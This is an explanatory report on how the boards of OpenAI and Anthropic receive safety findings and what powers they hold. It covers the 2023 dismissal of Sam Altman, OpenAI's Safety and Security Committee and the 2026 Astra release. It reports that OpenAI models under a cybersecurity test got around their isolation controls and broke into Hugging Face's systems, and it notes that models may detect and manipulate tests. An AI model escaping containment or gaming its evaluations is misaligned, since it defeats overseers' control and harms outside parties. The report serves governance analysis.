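# How the boards of AI companies are briefed on safety and security, and what they can review

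## What a board is for and how safety information reaches it

A company's board of directors appoints and oversees its executives and holds final authority over the company. At developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that authority covers safety and security, including whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether the company's safeguards work, and what has gone wrong since release. Directors rely on others to test models and learn the results through briefings, which are written or spoken reports from executives or specialists, given on a schedule or after an event.

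### Board, management and committees

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. The State of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* places a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board, and "direction" is the more accurate word for a large company. Management, meaning the chief executive and the other executives, runs the company day to day and makes most decisions, usually including the decision to release a product. The board chooses and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest commitments and reviews how the rest of the business is going. The chief executive usually has a seat on the board, but most directors of a large company have careers elsewhere, and the full board may meet only several times a year.

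Boards assign particular subjects to committees of a few directors. Audit committees are standard at listed companies, and financial firms often have a risk committee too, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal that adapts the practice of older industries to AI. Delaware law lets a board delegate nearly all of its powers to a committee. For companies formed since July 1996, the main exceptions are changing the bylaws and approving matters on which shareholders must vote. A safety committee may therefore have the power to halt a release, or it may only read reports and ask questions. The bylaws or the board resolution that created the committee define its powers, which can't be inferred from its name.

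Part-time directors, who usually have no staff of their own, depend on papers that management writes. Under Delaware law, a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees or board committees is "fully protected". Few outsiders would serve on a board without a rule like this, but it also gives directors little legal reason to investigate further when a report seems complete. However, directors also have a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for learning of serious problems and to act on its warnings.

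The people who write the board's papers are the same people whose work it is judging. Some bad news may also be lost before it reaches them. Campos and colleagues warn that incentives to report good results at each level of management can leave senior executives with only a small fraction of the information that bears on risk, and the board sits one level further up. According to the chapter *Changing nature and functions of boards of directors*, for example, the board of the US bank Wells Fargo failed to monitor top management and prevent the bank's crisis, even if most directors knew nothing of the practices behind it and opposed them.

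Older industries try to correct for this by giving the board information from outside the chain of command. Campos and colleagues recommend a chief risk officer who challenges risky decisions but doesn't make them, a central staff that prepares risk information for the board, and internal audit, a team inside the company that reports to the board's audit committee. By late 2025, AI developers had committed to little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers. Eight scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. These scores measure written commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse.

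### Safety evaluations, safety frameworks and public benefit corporations

Much of the safety information that reaches a board begins as a safety evaluation, which tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes two kinds. Automated tests have a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. "Deep dives" are slower and include laboratory studies and attempts by human experts to draw out harmful help. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, along with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound, because later techniques may draw out more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also warns that AI may become increasingly able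 to detect and manipulate tests. So when a director reads that a model stayed below a threshold, it means that testers had not drawn out the dangerous capability by a certain date, and the model may still have it. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can be serious. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) announced that its model Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level.

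A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to train or release a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. The important passages for directors cover when they hear of a result and whether they have a say in what follows. Stelling and colleagues found that rules for go or no-go decisions were the strongest part of decision-making in the twelve frameworks, with ten developers scoring at least 50%. They also found phrases such as "may consider" attached to major steps like pausing development, and could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto. The frameworks also change often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported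 that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's directors must also balance the interests of the people the company's activities affect (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule on safety. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the company to restructure in 2025, they obtained a commitment that directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, calls this the most important of the 20 concessions the two officials secured. These rules affect how directors should weigh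 risks they already know about, but do not help them find out about risks in the first place.

### The path of a safety finding

A finding usually goes from a test team to an internal review group, then to an executive for a decision, and then in summary to a board committee and the full board. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of the first half of this process, and Stokel-Walker described the same division of roles in November 2026.

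An invented example illustrates which details can be lost before a test result reaches the board. Testers ask a new model to attempt twenty simulated break-ins and treat twelve successes as the warning level. The model succeeds at eleven. Faults in the test set-up caused three of its nine failures, and one tester believes that another week with better tools would take the model past twelve.

Under OpenAI's procedure, staff compile the test results and any noteworthy observations on how to interpret them into a Capabilities Report. Detail is lost first, because a large body of test records is reduced to a score and some remarks, and the three faulty runs appear only if the author thinks them worth mentioning. It can also be unclear who the test team is. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported the team's break-up in July 2026 and that OpenAI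 disputes this.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's internal review group. Its members can recommend deeper testing or determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, they also assess a Safeguards Report, which covers the planned protections, the risk that would remain and any notable limits to the information. Executives appoint the members to one-year terms. They also appoint the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework doesn't require anyone to pass on a minority view. If the tester's worry convinces two members but not the chair, their dissent may not reach anyone outside the group.

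The chief executive or a designee then decides, and can accept any remaining risk. Executives can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Because a release decision is yes or no, uncertainty tends to get lost at this stage. For example, eleven successes against a warning level of twelve, with three void runs, may be reported only as "below the threshold".

Management then briefs the directors, but the framework does not specify what a summary for them must contain. OpenAI promises the board's Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes", and the committee can review decisions and require further reports. The framework does not require executives to show the committee a finding before release, so a committee that meets a month after a launch may only learn of the finding then. The committee reports to the full board, which must also discuss finance and strategy,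 and by that stage the break-in tests may take up a single line.

Some of this compression is unavoidable. Directors who received every test record would miss the important parts as easily as directors who received one sentence. A good summary helps them, provided they can recover what the author left out. Anthropic's procedure preserves more of the argument. Its specialists draft a Risk Report, a recurring assessment of the catastrophic risks of its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, then approve the report. Afterwards they send the board their decision, the report and the internal feedback. Directors can therefore read the criticism, though usually after the decision has been made.

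Incidents take a different route because they begin with an event rather than a planned test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, says that staff assess how severe a possible incident is, notify the appropriate internal teams, investigate, and determine whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The passage on incidents does not mention the board, though the internal response plan it refers to may.

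### Four levels of board power

Directors who receive a finding may have very different powers over what happens next. In practice, these differences are clearest when directors do nothing, either because they are busy or because nobody has told them enough to worry.

| The board's position | What management must do | What happens if directors do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Tell the board, often after deciding | The decision stands |
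| Consulted | Ask for the board's view before deciding | Management decides without it |
| Must approve | Obtain the board's agreement before acting | The decision waits |
| Can stop | Nothing, unless the board intervenes | The decision goes ahead |

Anthropic's policy contains the first three. The board is informed of an ordinary Risk Report after executives approve it. Executives consult the board when they choose outside reviewers for a report. They need its approval to change the policy, and for any Risk Report in which the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers already create.

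The power to stop a release is clearest at OpenAI. Under the company's framework, the board may reverse an executive decision. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum with California's attorney general also gives the Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Any Delaware board could probably claim a similar power from its general authority over the business, but if the power is explicit, directors do not have to argue about whether they have it. It is less clear whether Anthropic's board can stop an individual release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer such decisions to the board.

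If a decision needs the board's approval, management must brief the board before going ahead. This is one advantage over giving directors only the power to stop a decision, since they would then have to learn about it early enough to act. They can order a model withdrawn after launch, but they cannot undo what people have already done with it.

### Five questions for comparing boards

Arrangements vary so much between companies, and between AI and older industries, that a comparison needs fixed questions:

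1. What triggers a briefing? It may be a date in the calendar, a test result above some level, an incident, or a request from a director.
2. Who writes it? The author may be the executive who took the decision, a specialist who advised on it, or someone with no part in it.
3. What does it contain? A conclusion alone gives directors much less to work with than a conclusion with the evidence, the doubts and the objections of staff.
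4. Who outside management checks it? Candidates include internal auditors, outside reviewers and regulators, and their access to unredacted material matters as much as their independence.
5. What can the board do with it? The answer is one or more of the four positions in the table, together with the time left in which to act.

All five questions are hard to answer because companies almost never publish board papers. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because companies are "not required to make very much public". The evidence therefore comes from other sources. Published policies record what a company has promised to do. Securities filings carry legal penalties for false statements, but lawyers write them for investors and describe committees in general terms. Lawsuits sometimes make minutes and emails public,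 mostly from companies where something had already gone badly wrong. Former directors and executives have also testified about what a board knew, often while in dispute with one another.

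## OpenAI's board before November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Four days later it agreed to take him back. Much of the public evidence about what the directors knew comes from Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor. Musk accused Altman and others of abandoning the company's charitable mission, and former directors and executives testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026.

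Their testimony calls for some caution, because several witnesses had fallen out with Altman or had ties to Musk. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that she became concerned about Altman's leadership while on the board, California Insider reported. But she had sometimes passed Musk information about OpenAI after he left its board in 2018, according to Local News Matters (2026). The jury did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the board. It took less than two hours on May 18 to side with OpenAI, which had argued that Musk sued too late, KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported.

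### What the directors had to go on

OpenAI's board had six members just before it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at the company. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent directors. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Dismissing the chief executive required a majority of directors, so the three independent directors needed the vote of at least one insider.

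McCauley joined the board in 2018 and testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors. But the structure depended on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. OpenAI had not yet published a safety framework, so no public policy specified which results executives had to report to directors, or when.

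OpenAI did have one formal check on new models, the Deployment Safety Board, a review group it ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. Despite its name, it was not a board of directors. Microsoft described the process in a policy document that AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates to October 26, 2023. The two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. They set up the process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4. In principle, directors could have learned about safety decisions from the group's records instead of relying on Altman. But in the episodes that later became public, they seem to have heard about its work mainly from him, or by chance from staff.

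### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board in advance, according to former director Helen Toner. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in a podcast interview in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). She gave the same account under oath two years later and testified that directors were routinely not told about major developments (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

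Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after Altman's dismissal, responded to the podcast for the company. He cited the conclusions of an outside review and pointed out that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Neither point contradicts what Toner said about ChatGPT. Her claim is also more credible than a general complaint about secrecy because it is so specific that a single dated email to the directors could disprove it.

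Directors might have learned of ChatGPT's launch at a scheduled briefing, but only if executives had already decided on it by then and thought it important enough to mention. The executives may not have expected ChatGPT to matter much. A rule that directors receive notice before any public release would have been more reliable, because it would not have depended on anyone guessing which products would succeed.

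### The test of GPT-4 in India

In 2022, before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India without the approval of the Deployment Safety Board. Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described the episode in a book about Altman. According to Windows Central's summary of Hagey's reporting, an independent director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* identifies the director as McCauley, based on a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

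Microsoft disputed part of this for some time. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, later told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft has since confirmed that they had, as Madhyamam reported.

It is much less clear what Altman knew. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Hagey's book, lists the test among the things he failed to tell the board. But according to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without telling OpenAI's leaders at the time. If that is right, Altman could have withheld the news at the board meeting only if he had learned of the test by then. Someone at OpenAI evidently had, since an employee told McCauley about it.

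A scheduled briefing would not have been enough, because the board did meet and nobody mentioned the test. The directors needed a rule that any deployment without approval counts as an incident, and a named person other than the chief executive who must report it to them. Even then, the review group could only report deployments it knew about.

### What Altman said about safety approvals

Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports Toner's broadest charge, that Altman "on multiple occasions" gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said this left directors with almost no way to know how well those processes worked.

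According to Hagey's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint group with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found out that the group had approved only one. A director who believed all three had been approved would have had little reason to question the two that had not.

This doesn't show that Altman lied. He may have misremembered, or been referring to approvals he expected soon. The group's records could show what it had approved by the meeting, but not what Altman believed. Taylor's 2024 reply to Toner addressed why the board dismissed Altman, but did not settle whether he had described the safety process accurately.

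Toner found the error in Altman's briefing because another source existed. If the Deployment Safety Board had sent its decisions directly to the directors, they could have compared its list with Altman's the same day. More frequent briefings would not have helped, because Altman could have repeated the inaccurate statement every quarter.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

The best sworn evidence concerns a conversation between Altman and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. Murati testified by video that Altman had told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the Deployment Safety Board, and that this was incorrect, Futurism reported. According to AI Directory, she had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and found his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went through the review. A lawyer for OpenAI who questioned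 Sutskever about this dispute called it "the Turbo matter", after GPT-4 Turbo.

Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Her testimony carries more weight than most of the evidence in the case because she spoke about her own dealings with Altman.

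Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a more serious claim, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, which conflicts with Murati's account. Molo put his version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. According to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer replied that if Molo's description was accurate, no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. That principle is reasonable, but Schizer was answering a hypothetical question and had no direct knowledge of the release. OpenAI called three experts to rebut his views on how nonprofits normally operate, Local News Matters reported.

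If Murati's account is accurate, a scheduled briefing would almost certainly have missed the problem, because GPT-4 Turbo went through the review and a table of releases and approvals would have looked normal. A director would have wanted to know that Altman had misreported a lawyer's advice in a way that would have let a model skip a safety check. Only Murati or Kwon could have told the board, and they would have needed a way to do so without going through Altman.

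### Sutskever's memo

Murati's account eventually reached the directors through Sutskever. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever confided his own concerns about Altman. In his deposition on October 1, 2025, Sutskever said that the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, then asked him for screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo and, on its first page, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

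Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He thought it was appropriate to dismiss Altman and had considered it for at least a year, but until several directors left, too many of the board's members were friendly with Altman.

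The memo gave the directors more detail than any briefing had, but much of it was unchecked. Sutskever testified that he had not asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, and did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board or whether Altman had wanted it to. The memo also included a story about Altman's earlier career that Murati had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever had not asked Lightcap about it, and said that in hindsight "secondhand knowledge is an invitation for further investigation". He had suggested people for the directors to interview, but did not know whether any director had followed up.

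This admission was useful to OpenAI. Sutskever still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But he also confirmed that the accusation on the first page had been his view at the time, and Murati's later testimony supports part of what he wrote. The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo is therefore better now than it was in November 2023, although the directors could have obtained it then by speaking to Kwon.

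The directors also had reasons beyond the safety episodes for dismissing Altman. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern relating to his honesty and his resistance to oversight. She has said, for example, that he did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. A pattern like this can justify dismissing a chief executive, because a board can do little oversight if it can't trust its main source of information. But it is hard to prove to outsiders, who can find an innocent explanation for each example.

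### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, two new directors, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, oversaw an investigation of his dismissal. They chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it, according to a December update from OpenAI (2023). The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's AI development, or its finances. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement had accurately described its reasons. But it concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and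 without giving him a chance to respond.

OpenAI did not publish the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024). The summary omits the evidence and the names of the people interviewed. It does not mention the Deployment Safety Board or any of the four episodes above. WilmerHale also looked at "additional issues" it had identified, but the summary does not list them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the firm thought Altman's statements to the board were false, or whether it examined them individually.

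WilmerHale's finding about product safety concerns the directors' motives. They could have had no complaint about the safety of any particular model and still believed that Altman had misinformed them about how the company approved models. Toner's account is therefore compatible with the finding, and she herself rejected the theory that a technical advance had frightened the board. The finding is evidence against the popular story that the directors acted to stop a dangerous model.

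Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back, so they had some reason to want the matter closed. Sutskever, however, testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. When the review ended, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to the board. It also added three directors and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which could have given someone in Murati's position another way to raise a concern. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee later that year. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she worried that the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

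### Why the dismissal did not hold

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run OpenAI without its staff and investors. Brockman, whom the other directors had removed as chair without warning, resigned the same day. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, as Fortune (2024) reported. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the directors to resign and Altman to return, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. This made the employees' threat to leave more credible, since they would probably have jobs elsewhere.

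The directors had not expected this reaction. Sutskever testified that he had thought employees would not "feel strongly either way". OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her position is defensible for a charity whose purpose is not to preserve a business, but it was unlikely to reassure people whose jobs depended on that business. Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever opposed the idea, and the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

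No other body overruled the directors. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held three of the four remaining seats. They could have refused to reinstate Altman, but the company might then have lost almost all its employees.

The board's brief explanation made it harder to win anyone over. The board told employees and investors that Altman had not been candid, but not what he had said, to whom, or why it mattered. McCauley testified that directors meanwhile heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff and describing the dismissal as "an evil coup". The board had given staff very little information to help them judge between the two accounts.

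The way the directors had gathered their evidence made it hard for them to explain much more. Publishing the screenshots would probably have identified Murati as the source just as she became interim chief executive. They had not put the accusations to Altman, so they did not know which ones he would admit and which he could rebut. If they had published the story about GPT-4 Turbo, a reporter could have exposed how little they had checked by asking whether the model had actually skipped its safety review.

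A few well-documented examples, such as the joint group's record of which GPT-4 enhancements it had approved, might have persuaded some senior staff to wait for an investigation. The examples alone would probably not have kept the board from reversing its decision to remove Altman, because Microsoft would still have wanted him and employees would still have had a financial stake in keeping the company together.

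## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's directors had no safety committee when they dismissed Altman in November 2023. The company created the Safety and Security Committee six months later, and it is now the main body through which directors hear about dangerous capabilities, safeguards and incidents. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that develops and sells the models. The committee can stop a release. Much less is public about when it has done so, or what executives had told its members at the time.

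### From recommendations to oversight

OpenAI's board formed the committee on May 28, 2024, soon after the company began training its next major model. OpenAI (2024) announced that the first members included four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five senior employees also had seats, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

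The committee could learn a lot about how OpenAI tested its models, because several of its members were in charge of the testing. But it was badly placed to check management. The employees on it worked for Altman, who was also a member, so they would have had to raise any complaint about him in front of him. Altman would have been reviewing decisions that he or his executives had made.

The arrangement lasted less than four months. On September 16, 2024, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the committee would become "an independent Board oversight committee". Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. OpenAI no longer listed any executives or employees as members. The committee, along with the full board, would oversee launches and could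 delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". That wording left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release if the rest of the board disagreed.

### What OpenAI promised to tell directors

In the same announcement, OpenAI promised directors five kinds of information:

- Company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases.
- The committee and the full board would receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models.
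- They would also receive reports on monitoring after release.
- The committee would have regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams.
- The full board would receive periodic briefings on safety and security.

Only the briefings on evaluations are tied to an event, a "major" release, and OpenAI did not define "major". The other items follow a timetable that it did not publish. Under this list, even a serious incident does not trigger a briefing. A dangerous test result in a model that OpenAI never intends to release does not trigger one either, although a regular report on future models might eventually include it.

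Executives or their staff would presumably write most of this material. The exception is the contact with safety staff, which could be the most valuable item because directors had learned of the GPT-4 test in India only from an employee. But OpenAI referred to "representatives" of the teams without saying who chooses them or whether an executive is present when they speak.

The committee had already gone through the process with o1, a model released that month. It reviewed the criteria OpenAI had used to judge whether o1 was fit to launch, and the test results. Directors need both, because with only the results they would have to accept management's view of what counts as a pass. OpenAI also said the committee would approve a new safety framework with "clearly defined success criteria" for launches.

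### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (PBC). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, had reviewed the plan because they are responsible for protecting the interests of charities' beneficiaries. Both agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement with numbered terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments Jennings obtained, which are largely the same as California's.

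The committee remains part of the nonprofit, whose directors owe their duties to OpenAI's mission and the public. The public benefit corporation (PBC) also has shareholders. To limit their influence, a rule requires PBC directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not investors' financial interests "or any other interest". A PBC director deciding whether to delay a model therefore can't weigh the sales it would lose to a competitor. The director could still argue that OpenAI needs revenue to pursue its mission, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish that from an argument made for investors' benefit. The rule probably helps most when a director already wants a delay, because colleagues can't reply that investors would object.

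The committee may require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Suppose a model succeeds at eleven simulated break-ins and the warning level is twelve. The committee could stop the release without having to show that the true score was twelve. This power matters because companies write thresholds in advance, for dangers they have already thought of.

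California's agreement also requires the nonprofit and the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. This right could be stronger than the power to halt, because it does not depend on directors learning of a launch in time. The agreement describes the right as consistent with existing practice. But only the attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, and Not For Private Gain, the coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not said publicly which actions it thinks the right covers.

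Kolter, the committee's chair, sits on the nonprofit's board and cannot be a director of the PBC. He may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives everything regularly shared with PBC directors, plus any additional information they get about AI safety and security. These rights prevent executives from briefing the PBC's board without him, but they do not give him information that executives withhold from both boards.

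State officials have some ways to check that OpenAI keeps to these terms. The nonprofit must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, senior PBC staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. But neither California's agreement nor Delaware's list sets a deadline for telling the committee about an incident or a dangerous test result.

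### Where the committee can step into a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects the recommendation, and the committee oversees management's decision. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release, so the committee could have reason to intervene long before a launch.

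| Stage | Who acts first | What the committee could do | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and internal testing | Research and security staff | Require stronger safeguards | That a model is nearing the Critical level or has got around its controls |
| Judging the test results | Safety Advisory Group | Ask for more evidence | How close the result was, which tests failed to run properly, and who disagreed |
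| Release decision | The chief executive or a designee | Withhold approval, or delay or halt the release | The launch date and the risk that would remain |
| After release | Management | Require further safeguards | What monitoring has found, and any incidents |

The committee's authority is most explicit over releases. The agreements name halting a release as the strongest measure it can require, and do not mention stopping a training run. The committee could probably still demand a pause in training, because its remit covers development as well as deployment and a pause could count as a safeguard. However, an executive would have more room to dispute that demand than an order to halt a release.

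The committee is more likely to be limited by a lack of information than by a lack of legal authority. A member who reads only "below the threshold" has no particular reason to ask for another week of testing. If the committee first sees the evaluations two days before a launch, members can still say no, but they have little time to check whether their concerns are justified.

Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit is the best public evidence of how the committee works in practice. According to Not For Private Gain, he said that the committee had "formally requested a delay" of models twice. On many other occasions, he said, its members had asked for more data before their "final review", which had also held a model back, and nobody had pushed back. His mention of a final review suggests that the committee does see major models before launch, which the framework doesn't require.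 The passages that the coalition quotes don't identify the models or explain the committee's concerns. He testified in spring 2026, so both formal requests came before the events of that summer.

"Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," Kolter told the Associated Press in an interview that Fortune (2025) published. The committee's concerns could range from help with weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. That is a lot to review for what SecurityWeek described as a four-person panel, whose members are all part-time.

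### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on July 21. It said it was tightening the controls on its research systems, accepting somewhat slower research, and was "regularly briefing" the committee on those controls and their impact. It also said the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026) three days later.

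OpenAI has publicly outlined the committee's part in the response, but has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team had seen instances of disallowed internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 were not aware of the significance of what that team had seen. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27, but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Testing resumed on July 7, after repairs. The public accounts attribute these decisions to responders or to the company, and don't name an executive who approved the restart.

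If the warning did not reach the leaders in charge of the response, they could not have passed it on to the committee. A member might still have heard about it from the safety team, which is one purpose of regular contact with staff. But the team would have had to recognise that the problem was serious enough to raise with a director, and OpenAI says that people understood its wider implications only later.

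OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. No board committee can work that fast, and it shouldn't try to, but restarting is less urgent. The tests that resumed on July 7 could have waited a few days for the committee to ask what had gone wrong, and a rule requiring its approval to restart after a serious containment failure would have given it the chance to do so.

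The committee had access to some evidence from outside management, although it came after the damage. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's account of what the models had done, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. This was a considerable improvement on 2023, when directors relied on screenshots that nobody had checked.

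### The August slowdown and the release of Astra

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Constantin writes in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (2026) that this may have been the first time a leading developer slowed down because of what its own model could do.

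The slowdown extended beyond Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, designated Astra as Critical on September 1, and released Astra two days later.

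OpenAI attributed each of these decisions to "we" and did not mention the committee in its posts of August 7, August 18, September 1 or September 3. A research vice president, Amelia Glaese, discussed the Critical designation with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The committee may have approved every step, or management may have decided and told the committee afterwards. The approval right in California's agreement makes it more likely that the committee approved the release itself, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

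The committee would have had difficulty judging whether Astra's safeguards were good enough, because the Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level. OpenAI had intended to update the framework for this reason before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain criticises OpenAI for designating Astra as Critical without making the update, and says the company was improvising its protections. OpenAI promised on August 18 to revise the framework, but until it did, directors had no detailed standard to compare the safeguards with.

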